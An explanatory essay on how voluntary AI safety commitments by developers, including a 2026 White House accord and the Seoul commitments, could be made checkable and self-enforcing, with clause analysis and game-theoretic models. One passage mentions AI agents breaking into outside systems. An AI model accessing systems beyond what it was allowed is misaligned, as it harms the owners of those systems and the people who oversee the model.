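# Enforcing voluntary commitments among AI developers when the agreement has no expulsion or sanction rules

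## What voluntary AI agreements contain and what they leave out

Voluntary AI agreements are public promises by AI developers to do things that no law required. The companies mostly promise to test their models for dangerous abilities, protect them from theft, and tell governments and the public about the risks. The first prominent set dates from July 2023, when seven American companies made eight commitments at the White House. More followed in 2024, at a security conference in Munich and an AI summit in Seoul. The latest is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the Accord), a one-page document that President Trump and executives of six companies signed on 29 September 2026.

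Under all of these texts, a company can sign, later stop doing what it promised, and remain on the list of signatories. The Accord, for instance, calls for each company to work with an outside auditor. If one of the six never hires one, the Accord has no clause on who should object, no fine and no procedure for removing the company. It also has no rule on whether the other five must still keep their own promises. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", the Hindustan Times reported, and the text by itself has little force beyond that.

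Six terms come up again and again in this subject, and everyday usage blurs several of them.

- A *commitment* is a public promise by a developer that no law required it to make. In 2023 the seven companies promised to test their systems before release, partly with independent experts.
- A *sanction* is a penalty that the agreement itself provides for a breach. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves, fines members that break its rules.
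- *Expulsion* removes a member for good. The League of Nations expelled the Soviet Union in December 1939, after the invasion of Finland.
- *Suspension* removes a member's rights for a time. The Commonwealth shut Zimbabwe out of its councils in March 2002.
- *Exit* is a member's own formal departure. Access Now, a digital-rights group, resigned from the Partnership on AI in October 2020.
- *Defection* is breaking or abandoning a commitment, usually while remaining a member. A company that promised in Seoul to publish a safety framework, never published one and stayed on the list would have defected.

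A signatory that no longer wants to keep its promise has little reason to withdraw, because withdrawing requires an announcement that invites questions. Quietly breaking the promise avoids those questions, at least until somebody notices, so this is the case an agreement most needs to cover.

### Four kinds of instrument

The simplest kind of agreement is a promise to a government, such as the 2023 commitments and the Accord. A president invites companies to the White House, they make promises, and his staff publish them. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is similar, with the major difference that a statute backs it.

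When companies from many countries make a joint commitment at a summit, no single government has authority over all of them. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) had 16 signatories at launch, including Zhipu from China, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, and Mistral from France. The Munich accord of February 2024, on deceptive AI content in that year's elections, was the same type of agreement.

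An industry consortium is an organisation with a board, a budget and fees. The two most relevant here are the Frontier Model Forum, a small group of leading developers, and the Partnership on AI, which is much broader and also includes universities, charities and media organisations. The term "member" has a settled legal meaning only in a consortium, so only a consortium can expel a member through a formal act that has effects of its own.

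The last source of commitments is a company's own policy, usually called a frontier safety policy. Several developers publish one, stating which risks they will test their models for and what they will do when a model crosses a threshold. The Seoul signatories promised to publish such frameworks, so part of what each company owes under that joint agreement depends on a document that it alone writes and can change.

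### The main agreements side by side

| Agreement | Date | Signatories | Who checks | Penalty | Exit rule | Removal rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partnership on AI | September 2016 | More than 100 organisations | No audit of members against its tenets | None in the tenets | None in the tenets; members have resigned | None in the tenets; a matter for the bylaws |
| White House commitments | July 2023 | 7 companies at launch, 16 by July 2024 | No appointed checker; outside experts do part of the testing | None | None; meant to last until regulation covers the same issues | None |
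| Frontier Model Forum | July 2023 | 6 companies | Evidence on entry; no published check afterwards | None in the published criteria | No published procedure; three-year minimum of funding | None in the published criteria; a matter for the bylaws |
| Munich election accord | February 2024 | 20 companies at launch | No appointed checker | None | None; tied to the 2024 elections | None |
| Seoul commitments | May 2024 | 16 companies at launch | Each company, which explains how outsiders take part, "if at all" | None | None; a company may change its approach if it gives reasons in public | None |
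| EU Code of Practice | July 2025 | About two dozen providers at first; xAI signed one chapter only | The European Commission's AI Office | None in the Code; fines under the EU's AI Act | None in its chapters | None in its chapters |
| The Accord | September 2026 | 6 companies | An internal team, an auditor of the company's choice and a board committee | None | None | None |

The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) is a fact sheet. In a longer accompanying document, the companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulation covering substantially the same issues came into force, so the expiry date effectively depends on Congress. The fact sheet has no provision for a company that wants to leave sooner.

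When no organisation runs an agreement, the nearest thing to expulsion is for whoever keeps the list of signatories to remove a name. The American government kept the 2023 list. It added eight companies in September 2023, and in July 2024 the White House announced that Apple had joined the existing 15. That announcement is now on an archived Biden administration website that is no longer updated. Inflection AI, one of the original seven, is still listed although Microsoft hired most of its staff in March 2024, and no one is now responsible for saying whether its signature still counts.

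The entries under "who checks" also differ more than they may seem to. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the Accord has no common, government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. Each company picks its own examiner, and the signatories are to work out standards among themselves at regular meetings. The National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* adds that no federal agency is assigned to supervise compliance.

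The government followed up on 3 December 2026, when members of the administration's AI task force met the signatories and set dates, as reported in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. The language on board committees was softer, stating that the companies "will aim to" have one meet by the January date to review compliance. Dates help because a missed date is much easier to see than a weak control. The White House statement, as CNA reported it, did not say what would happen if a company missed one.

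### Can the consortia remove a member?

The consortia may well have expulsion rules that the summit texts lack. A nonprofit corporation has bylaws, and the bylaws of American trade associations commonly include a procedure for removing a member, even if only for unpaid fees.

The Frontier Model Forum's published rules are almost all about admission. According to its *Membership* page, a company must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale. It must have a record on safety, including published guidelines for evaluating risks and a review process that may delay or suspend a model's deployment. It must also take part in the Forum's work and help pay for it for at least three years. The Forum's *Our mission* page defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms every model that has been widely deployed for a year or more.

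These criteria include no procedure for a member that stops meeting them. They apply to "member firms", in the present tense, so a member that withdrew its risk guidelines would arguably no longer qualify. By the same logic, neither would a member whose models fell more than a year behind, which suggests that the Forum wrote the criteria with applicants in mind. The three-year minimum is the closest thing to an exit rule. If it applied to the four founders (Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) from the start, it expired for them in July 2026. All four were still members in June 2026, along with Amazon and Meta, when the Forum's director, Meserole (2026), testified to a congressional subcommittee.

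The Frontier Model Forum's members would themselves decide any removal. The Forum's annual tax return, in a copy on the site Siviq, describes a single class of voting members, each of which may appoint one director. Its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists six directors, one from each company, most of them policy executives. To expel a member, five competitors would presumably have to act against the sixth while its own director sat on the board. The Forum also has a financial reason to keep its members, because it is funded by their fees. Its operating revenue was $3 million in fiscal 2025, so if the six paid equal shares, losing one would cost it about $500,000, though that is a very small sum for the member companies.

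A removed company might miss out on information. In March 2025 the members signed an agreement to tell one another about flaws in their models, such as ways around the safeguards; threats from people trying to steal or manipulate the models; and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The sharing is voluntary, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, so the others could in principle tell a defector less without expelling it. This partial exclusion may be a more realistic threat than expulsion.

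The Partnership on AI asks its members to support eight tenets, on matters such as openness about research, accountability to the people whom AI affects and understandable systems. The tenets are so broad that it would be hard to prove a member had broken one. They include no procedure for removal, so whether the Partnership can expel a member depends on its bylaws. The members whose departures drew notice, the Chinese company Baidu and Access Now, both chose to leave in 2020. Access Now complained in its resignation letter that it had not seen the Partnership change how member companies behaved. It left while the companies it was dissatisfied with stayed, whereas an expulsion rule is meant to remove members that break their commitments.

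Neither organisation includes its bylaws in its annual tax return, but they may be available through its application for tax exemption. American law requires a tax-exempt organisation to show that application and its supporting papers to anyone who asks, and the bylaws are normally among them. A request should work for the Partnership, which is a charity. It is less certain to work for the Forum, because a trade association can claim exemption without filing an application. Anyone whose plan depends on a removal rule should ask for the bylaws first.

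Some developers may now want a body with stronger enforcement powers. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly planning one modeled on FINRA (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). FINRA can expel a firm, which ends most of the firm's business because federal law requires nearly every broker that deals with the public to belong. No law requires AI developers to belong to a comparable body. Unless Congress added such a requirement, a developer expelled from the new body could go on training and selling models as before.

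Membership is a problem for such a plan too. Only Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI both belong to the Forum and signed the Accord. Nvidia and xAI signed the Accord but are not in the Forum. Amazon and Microsoft are in the Forum, but the Hindustan Times places Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, at the White House meeting and not among those who signed. The Forum therefore could not enforce the Accord against all its signatories, even if the Forum's members wanted it to, because a third of the signatories are outside the Forum.

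### Consequences that the text does not provide

A developer that breaks an agreement without sanctions can still face consequences from outside the agreement, and these have four likely sources.

If a company breaks its commitments, the other members can withhold what they control, such as warnings about new attacks, joint research or a role in drafting standards. They can also stop complying themselves, which hurts a company that wanted its rivals restrained but also destroys the agreement.

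The public and a company's own staff can also react to a breach. Journalists can compare the company's conduct with its promise, and employees, who usually know first, can object, go to the press or quit. All of this depends on somebody finding out, and on the promise being precise enough for outsiders to recognise a breach.

Markets enforce voluntary commitments more through contracts than through disapproval. A bank or ministry that buys access to a model can require the promised audit in its purchase terms, and an insurer can make the audit a condition of cover. If the developer then misses the audit, it breaches a contract and the other party can sue, even if the original promise was unenforceable.

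A voluntary promise can have legal consequences. A false public statement about safety practices may count as deceiving consumers or investors. Legislators can also turn the promise into a legal duty, and the Accord's signatories allowed for this. The Accord's text, most of which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes, includes the remark that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

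None of these pressures is as reliable as a penalty set in advance would be. They vary with the news, the company's need for customers and who is in government. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 built on that year's commitments and required developers of the largest models to report their safety test results to the government. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025. The commitments did not change, but a developer that broke its promise to test then had less to fear from the federal government.

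## Establishing exactly what a signatory has promised

To show that a signatory has broken a promise, people need a version of it that is specific enough to check. It is almost impossible to show that a company has broken a promise to "take safety seriously", but a promise to "hire an outside auditor by 31 December" is broken if the company has hired nobody by then. Vague promises are best rewritten in checkable terms before a dispute begins, because afterwards everyone involved has a reason to prefer one reading.

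The method is to put five questions to each clause:

- Who has to act?
- What must they do?
- By when?
- What evidence would show that they did it?
- Who judges the evidence?

Where the text has no answer, it is better to leave a blank than to guess what the drafters meant. In a voluntary agreement the company usually fills the blanks itself, so a list of them shows how much discretion it has kept. Each finished statement can then be judged true, false or unknown. Many will be unknown, and that shouldn't count as a breach.

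### The Accord, clause by clause

A checker first needs the Accord's exact wording. *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*, a report by the Indian news agency ANI carried in The Tribune, gives the Accord's other title as "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The White House released the Accord through social media, and press transcriptions differ slightly. For example, the first layer covers "their models" in The Tribune and "its models" in The Western Journal. That difference is harmless, but a checker should still save a dated copy of the original.

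It can also be unclear who made the promise. Elon Musk signed for xAI, but the White House listed SpaceX among the companies at the December follow-up meeting. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, but the board with outside directors belongs to its parent company, Alphabet. The preamble also refers to what "every company" should do. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a reading of the text by the law firm Crowell & Moring, points out that far more companies deploy frontier models than train them. But only six companies signed, and the preamble cannot bind the rest.

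The Accord's four layers mix words that somebody could check with words that nobody could.

| Layer | What outsiders could check | What needs inside access | What the text leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Whether a model broke into an outside system, if the victim or the company reports it | Whether controls exist for cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, in training and in deployment | How good a "robust" control must be; which other areas count |
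| Internal team | Little, unless the company describes the team | Who is on the team and what powers it has | What it means to "empower" a team; how fast it must fix problems |
| External auditor or evaluator | The auditor's name, if somebody announces it | The contract, the scope of the work and the findings | What makes an auditor "independent"; how often it must report |
| Board committee | Its members and charter, if the company publishes them | Its minutes and the reports it receives | How closely it must "oversee" the work |

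No outsider can prove that a control is not "robust", because the Accord sets no standard for robustness. It is easier to check each company's promise to monitor its models' capabilities in the three named areas, during both training and deployment. A checker with access can ask six yes-or-no questions, one for each area at each stage. A company that never tested for chemical threats during training would fail one of them, regardless of how "robust" is defined.

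The first layer also appears to include an absolute promise to "ensure that its models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Read strictly, a single unintended break-in is a breach, but a more lenient reading is that the company only promised to have controls with that purpose, so a break-in means that the controls failed once. The grammar supports the lenient reading, since "to ensure" describes what the controls are for, but much of the public will probably assume the strict one. Asking each signatory now which reading it accepts would help, because Crowell & Moring already count recent break-ins by AI agents among the reasons for concern about these models.

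Both the internal team and the outside auditor are supposed to check whether the controls are "operating as intended". This phrase may be the biggest gap in the Accord, because the intention is presumably the company's own. Suppose a company designs a filter to block the 50 most obvious requests for help with a chemical weapon, and the filter blocks all 50. An auditor can truthfully report that it is operating as intended, even if a slightly reworded request gets through. Auditors treat whether a control is well designed and whether it operates as separate questions, and the second is the only one the Accord clearly covers.

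Some developers had already promised more than this on the security of their own systems. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), part of the charity's comparison of AI companies, quotes their frameworks on audits. Anthropic's framework recommends testing a sample of controls to see whether they operate, and independent validation of the company's threat modelling, its account of which attacks to worry about. OpenAI's requires regular third-party security audits for models with "High" capability. A company could claim that an audit like these satisfies the Accord's third layer. The claim would be weak, because these audits examine how well a company guards its systems, not whether its model can help somebody make a weapon. But the Accord does not rule it out, since it sets no minimum scope for the auditor's work.

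Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* counts the companies' freedom to choose their own auditors as an advantage because it avoids the problems of government licensing. But "independent" still needs a definition that some auditors could fail to meet, such as one that excludes auditors who sell the company other services. The signatories could also borrow a test from elsewhere, such as California, which passed laws in autumn 2026 that create a process for validating AI auditors, as Crowell & Moring note.

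The board committee is the easiest of the four to check. Boards keep records of the committees they create, and Alphabet, Meta and Nvidia already publish charters for their main ones. All three companies trade on Nasdaq, which defines an independent director, and the other signatories could adopt the same definition.

The Cato Institute also describes the companies' responsibilities as "explicit and clear". That is a fair description of the bodies each company must set up, but much less so of how well those bodies must work, and nothing in the four layers obliges a company to hold back a dangerous model. A signatory could have all four layers in place, learn from them that its model is dangerous, release it anyway, and argue that it had breached nothing. The best reply would be that the team and the committee must see that "any issues" are remediated, but the Accord does not define an issue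 or set a deadline for fixing one.

### What the December dates add

The meeting on 3 December 2026 provided the deadline, one of the details that had been missing. CNA reported the main parts of the White House's statement, which consist of four actions.

| Due | Action | Verb in the report | Public evidence required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor | "agreed" | None |
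| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for putting internal controls in place | "agreed" | The announcement |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls | "committed" | None |
| 31 January 2027 | Have the board committee meet to review compliance | "will aim to" | None |

"Committed" and "will aim to" are the White House's words, while "agreed" is the news agency's. A company that committed to having standards in place by 31 January has broken its word if it has none on that date, but one that aimed to hold a board meeting has broken its word only if it never really tried. If it scheduled the meeting for 28 January and then moved it to March, it could say that it had kept the promise, and disproving that would take evidence about its intentions.

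Press summaries tend to blur the distinction between an aim and a commitment. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes the news site Semafor on "official deadlines for four central goals", which puts the aim on the same level as the commitment. *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, says the companies "committed" to hiring the auditor as well. Anyone who relies on these summaries could accuse a company of breaking a promise it never made.

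The new wording also differs from the Accord in small ways. The Accord covers access to technical systems in "unintended" ways, while the December statement covers access in "unexpected" ways. The December version is weaker if a developer had predicted that its model might break into other systems, because a break-in would still be unintended but hardly unexpected. The phrase "minimum internal standards" is also weak, since a one-page document that the company wrote for itself would arguably qualify.

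A more basic weakness is that the dates come from a White House statement about a meeting with company representatives. The six executives signed the Accord themselves, but a company could later claim that the statement described the December discussion loosely. An easy remedy is to ask each company to confirm the four actions and dates in writing. If a company declines, it's much better to find out before the deadline than after.

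A checklist for 1 January 2027 would have 18 entries, covering an internal team, an auditor and an announced process for each of six companies. Only the six announcements have to be public. The other 12 entries should read "unknown" until the company, its auditor or the White House confirms what happened.

### The Seoul commitments: a firmer promise with a movable threshold

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024 are in some ways much stricter than the Accord. From the start, they required signatories to produce safety frameworks focused on severe risks by the next AI summit, in Paris in February 2025. Outsiders could check online whether signatories had met this deadline, and these checks showed that some had missed it.

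The Seoul text also includes a promise to stop, which the Accord lacks. Each company agrees to set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable unless reduced. If it cannot keep the risks below those thresholds, it will "not develop or deploy a model or system at all".

The difficulty is that each company sets its own thresholds. Under the text, a company should seek input from "trusted actors", including home governments "as appropriate", explain how it chose the thresholds, and give examples of intolerable situations. No outside body has to approve the thresholds, and the company itself assesses whether its model has crossed them.

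Two signatories could have models that give a biology student the same amount of help in making a known pathogen. One has set its threshold at any meaningful help to a novice, and the other at help that would let a novice finish the job without an expert. If neither can reduce the risk, the first company has to stop and the second can release its model. Both would have complied, even though their models pose the same danger to the public.

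The Seoul promise can still become quite precise for a particular company. Once the company publishes a threshold, a checker can substitute it for the general wording and ask about the company's tests of a named model. This produces different statements to check for each signatory, so a claim that "the Seoul signatories" are complying means little until somebody has read each company's framework. The statements also apply only while the framework they come from is in force.

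### Three ways out of a text

Companies that avoid keeping voluntary commitments usually rely on vague verbs, their right to revise their own policies, or clauses that depend on what competitors do.

Vague verbs are the most common reason a promise is unclear. "Aim", "empower", "support" and "explore" describe an attitude or an effort, so almost any activity satisfies them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared three developers' policies and found that all three expressed an intention to "explore" accountability mechanisms such as oversight by third parties or boards. A developer could fulfill that commitment by briefly considering such oversight and deciding against it. A reader can test a verb by asking what a company would have to do, or fail to do, to break the promise.

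METR found that the policies allow developers to update them as they learn more about the risks and improve their tests. This is reasonable, because a threshold written in 2024 may well have been in the wrong place, and a policy that could never change would soon be useless or ignored. But a company that expects to miss its own standard can avoid a breach by lowering the standard first. Anthropic's 2026 revision, which dropped a pledge to pause, changed what the company had promised without breaking any rule about revisions.

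Outsiders can limit the damage from policy revisions by judging each model against the policy in force when the company began training it, and by keeping copies of old versions. Companies could go further by giving notice, say 60 days, before weakening a safeguard, and by exempting models already in training from the change. Under either rule, a company could still revise its policy as it learns, but it could not move a threshold in the same week that a model crosses it.

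Clauses about competitors are the most interesting of the three, because a careful company has a good reason to want one. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's frontier safety policy, gained such a clause in April 2025. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI wrote when it announced the change, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. OpenAI can amend the framework at any time, so anyone who wants to rely on the 2025 clause should check that it is still in the current edition.

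The argument for such a clause is that a careful developer shouldn't be the only one bound. If a rival has already released a model that helps people carry out cyberattacks, an attacker can use that one, so strict limits on a second model may prevent very little harm. The careful developer also loses customers and revenue to the careless one, and probably some influence over how the industry develops. Another argument is that if a company would abandon its safeguards under this pressure anyway, it is more honest to admit that in advance and attach conditions.

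The argument against a clause like OpenAI's is that each lapse can release the next company from its promise. Suppose three developers start with equally strong safeguards, and the second and third both have such a clause. The first releases a model with weak safeguards. The second invokes its clause and lowers its safeguards to slightly above the first's. The third now has two rivals without comparable safeguards, so it has even more reason to lower its own. The first developer no longer stands out, so it has less reason to improve. If it weakens its safeguards again, the other two can lower theirs again.

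OpenAI's conditions would slow this process down, but I doubt that they would stop it.

Requiring a company to stay more protective than its rival only keeps it slightly more careful than the least careful developer. The condition about overall risk also becomes easier to meet after every lapse, because each company measures the risk of its release against a baseline that already includes the earlier releases. Each could truthfully claim that its own adjustment added little risk, even if the adjustments together added a lot. The conditions also do not require a company to restore its old safeguards once the rival has fixed its own.

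Such a clause is easier to defend if someone other than the company decides when it applies. For example, an outside evaluator could confirm the rival's lapse, and the adjustment could end after 90 days unless the evaluator renewed it.

### A vague clause, rewritten

The Accord's third layer is a good candidate for rewriting because the December statement already sets a date for it. A company must currently "partner with" an independent auditor or evaluator, who assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended".

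*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) makes two proposals that help establish what a signatory has promised. It proposes a scale of AI Assurance Levels for what an audit can and cannot conclude, with level 1 as the baseline for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. It also says that audits should cover the whole organisation, including models that a company uses only internally.

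The version below uses both. Its time periods are illustrative. Each company can choose its own auditor, so it could still look for a lenient one, but it would have to name that auditor publicly. The company's own thresholds remain the standard, as under the Seoul commitments, because the Accord has no common standard.

> By 31 December 2026, [legal name of the company] will sign a contract with an outside auditor that has no financial stake in the company and has sold it no other services in the previous two years. Within 14 days of signing, the company will publish the auditor's name and the scope of the audit. By 30 June 2027, and every 12 months after that, the auditor will complete an audit at AI Assurance Level 1 or higher. The audit will cover every frontier model the company trained or used during the period, including models it used only internally. For cybersecurity, biosecurity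 and chemical threats, the auditor will decide whether the company's controls were strong enough to keep risks below the thresholds the company had published before training began, and whether the controls worked. Within 30 days of each audit, the company will publish the auditor's conclusions in full, leaving out only details that the auditor agrees would help an attacker. If the company misses any of these dates, it has broken this commitment.

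## Testing whether members gain by keeping the promise

The Accord has no fines and no removal rule, so each signatory will keep even a precise promise only while it does better by complying than by defecting. Economists call an agreement that meets this condition self-enforcing. Testing for it requires rough estimates of what a company would gain from a breach, how likely the others are to notice, how they would respond, and how much the company cares about the future.

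### Two developers and a repeated choice

Suppose two developers have promised to spend three months testing each new model for dangerous abilities before releasing it. In each release cycle, each developer either runs the full tests or skips them and launches early. The table shows one developer's profit per cycle, in arbitrary units.

| | The other complies | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| It complies | R = 3 | 0 |
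| It defects | T = 5 | P = 1 |

These illustrative payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma. In any single cycle, a developer earns more by defecting, whether the other complies (5 instead of 3) or defects (1 instead of 0), but both earn more if they both comply (3 each) than if they both defect (1 each).

But release cycles repeat, and a developer that skips its tests now may lose the other developer's cooperation later. Suppose the other developer notices a breach with probability q per cycle, and both stop testing for good once it does. Each developer gives the next cycle a weight d, so with d = 0.9, a profit of 10 next cycle counts as 9 today. Impatience lowers d, and so does any chance that the agreement will soon stop mattering.

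A developer that always complies earns R in every cycle, which is worth R/(1 − d) in total. One that breaches once earns T now. After that it earns P forever if the other noticed, and R forever if not. Complying is at least as good when

R/(1 − d) ≥ T + d[qP + (1 − q)R]/(1 − d)

Multiplying both sides by (1 − d) and collecting terms gives

dq(R − P) ≥ (1 − d)(T − R)

The left-hand side is the expected loss of future cooperation from a breach, and the right-hand side is the immediate gain, measured on the same scale. The condition is the same for a developer that plans to cheat in every cycle until the other notices, because each time it goes undetected, it faces the same choice again.

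With the payoffs in the table, the condition is d ≥ 1/(1 + q). If the other member sees every breach, a weight of 0.5 on the next cycle is enough. If it sees one breach in four, the weight must be at least 0.8. In that second case, at d = 0.8, complying forever is worth 15. A breach earns 5 now, plus a one-in-four chance of a future worth 4 and a three-in-four chance of a future worth 12, for an expected total of 15.

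The same condition can be turned around to show how much detection an agreement needs.

| Weight on the next cycle (d) | Share of breaches the other must notice |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% |
| 0.6 | 67% |
| 0.7 | 43% |
| 0.8 | 25% |
| 0.9 | 11% |

For other payoffs, the result depends on the size of the temptation (T − R) relative to the value of cooperation (R − P), so one agreement can hold for some promises and fail for others. Hiring an auditor costs a large developer very little, so T might be 3.2 for that promise. If one breach in four is noticed, the developer gains by keeping the promise whenever d is above 0.29. Holding back a finished model for months could cost a great deal of money. If T is 13 for that promise, d must be at least 0.95.

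Ending cooperation for good is harsh, but a milder response may not deter anyone. With the payoffs in the table, a developer gains 2 now by breaching and loses at most 2 later from one cycle of retaliation, so it still benefits from the breach. Two cycles of retaliation can be enough, but at a d of 0.62 the other developer has to notice practically every breach. At a d of 0.9 it has to notice about 59% of them, compared with 11% when a breach ends cooperation for good. With long punishments, however, a false alarm destroys an agreement that both sides were keeping.

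### Decisive leads and hidden progress

If a lead could be decisive, T rises, since the defector may win the market permanently. More importantly, d, the weight on future cooperation, falls, because the threat to stop cooperating next year means little to a company that may no longer need cooperation by then. Suppose d is 0.9 and a new technique creates a 40% chance that whoever gets ahead in this cycle stays ahead for good. Then d drops to 0.54, and the share of breaches that the other developer must notice rises from 11% to 85%. If the chance is 50%, d drops to 0.45 and even certain detection is not enough.

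Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) similarly write in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that very rapid AI progress may make development more like a game played once than a repeated one, which would give developers less reason to cooperate.

Secrecy lowers q and delays detection, which gives a defector time to build a lead. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) analyses this delay in a model of two firms that choose how fast to develop AI. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, slower than the firms' top speed, and "pacing" means developing no faster than safety research. A firm sees its rival's progress only when the rival deploys a model. Suppose safety research moves at half the top speed and deployment lags six months behind internal development. A firm that secretly switches from pacing to top speed will then be three months of full-speed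 work ahead before its rival can react.

The rival can then race too, but it does not regain those three months. When the risk of disaster is moderate, Fudenberg and Koh find a maximum lag beyond which pacing breaks down. They suggest embedding outside evaluators, who shorten the lag by reporting on internal models. Few other ways to raise the chance of detection work before a model is public.

### When racing endangers the racer

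Developers may want mutual restraint more than the prisoner's dilemma assumes. At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He said "I think so", and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, agreed. Saying this on a stage did not bind them to anything, but if they meant it, R is larger than T for them. The right-hand side of the condition is then negative, and a developer that expects the others to comply will comply at any d and q. The remaining obstacle is the fear that the others won't comply.

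Such preferences make sense if racing could ruin the racer. In the model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, development that runs ahead of safety research creates a risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. The outcome depends on how large this risk is compared with the profit from faster progress:

- At low risk, racing forever is an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm gains by changing course alone, and lasting restraint is not.
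- At intermediate risk, both racing and pacing are equilibria.
- At high risk, pacing is an equilibrium and unconditional racing no longer is.

One of the paper's numerical examples falls in the middle range. Two firms that start level each earn 0.40 per unit of their initial profit if both pace, and about 0.34 if both race. A firm with a small lead that slows down while its rival keeps racing gets 0.3396, slightly less than the 0.3448 it would get by racing from the start. So each firm does what it expects the other to do. This is the most favourable setting for an agreement without sanctions, because a credible public promise can lead each firm to expect the other to pace, which makes pacing in its own interest.

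Both firms in the model know the true risk, but real developers disagree about it. If one signatory thinks the risk is intermediate and another thinks it is low, the second will race whatever the first promises, which gives the first a reason to race too. Whether an agreement holds therefore depends heavily on the signatory that thinks the risk is lowest.

Whether firms stop depends on trust as well as risk. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that suspect their rival may be a type that never stops. With little trust, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With moderate trust, the firms may stop at once or race to disaster, and with high trust, two rational firms almost always stop. Better monitoring can make things worse up to a point. If news of a rival's stop arrives faster, a firm loses less by waiting for the rival to stop first, and if both wait, neither stops. Even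 faster news restores the equilibrium in which both stop immediately. Stopping is irreversible in this model, so the result applies better to abandoning a line of research than to a short delay.

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) studied how people behave in such races in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. Pairs of participants chose between safe and unsafe development for at least five rounds. Unsafe development moved a player forward 1.5 steps instead of one and paid more immediately, but it raised that player's own risk of a setback after winning or tying. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

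The main predictions failed. Participants did not choose more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. In a further analysis of 338 participants, the best predictor of an unsafe choice was an unsafe choice by the opponent in the previous round, which raised the odds by roughly 80 to 90%. Players who fell behind also seemed to take more risks, though this effect was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis.

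These later findings are exploratory, so somebody should repeat the experiment before relying on them. They fit the repeated game's assumption that people answer defection with defection. But the players had made no promises to each other, and retaliation can spread unsafe development as well as punish a cheat.

When language models play the companies in a test of a draft agreement, their behaviour is a poor guide to what a board of directors would do. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes the same race with frontier models as players, and the models followed more extreme policies than people did.

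### Six members instead of two

The threat to abandon an agreement is credible between two developers. Once one defects, the other gets 0 if it keeps complying and 1 if it stops, so it will stop. If one of six developers defects, the other five might still earn 2.5 each by keeping the agreement among themselves, because five careful companies are enough to prevent most accidents. If they abandon it to punish the sixth, they earn 1 each. The defector can work out in advance that punishing it would leave the others worse off.

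The five companies could keep honoring the commitment, but a second company may then notice that the first broke it without penalty. The five need a penalty that falls mainly on the defector, such as partial exclusion from the warnings that members of the Frontier Model Forum share about new attacks.

Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, used two models of treaties that no outside party can enforce. One is a repeated game in which punishments must be "renegotiation-proof", meaning that countries would not prefer to forgive the cheat and start again. In the other, countries decide whether to join, knowing that the terms will depend on how many do. Both models imply that a treaty can achieve little more than having no treaty when many countries share the resource. Large coalitions are stable mainly when countries gain little by cooperating rather than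 acting alone.

In a simplified example with six developers, complying costs a company 10 and benefits all six equally by making an industry-wide disaster less likely. Members of the agreement comply only if they come out ahead as a group.

| | Large shared benefit | Small shared benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of complying, per company | 10 | 10 |
| Benefit to each of the six from one company's compliance | 4 | 2.2 |
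| Members in the stable agreement | 3 | 5 |
| Total gain from that agreement | 42 | 16 |
| Total gain if all six complied | 84 | 19.2 |

In the first column, three members each receive 12 and pay 10. If one left, the other two would receive only 8 each, less than the 10 they pay, and would give up, so the third stays. A fourth member would have a reason to leave, because it could collect 12 from the other three without paying anything. The agreement stops at three companies and achieves half of what is possible. In the second column, it takes five members to cover the cost, so five stay, but the possible gain is small.

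The six signatures on the Accord do not refute Barrett's result, which is about how many members will accept the burden of complying. Signing required almost nothing. AI agreements may be even harder to sustain than climate agreements, since a developer that stays out benefits from the others' caution and can also take their customers. On the other hand, six is a small group, and a few large companies can watch each other more easily than 150 countries can. Scholars also dispute whether states keep treaties for reasons like these.

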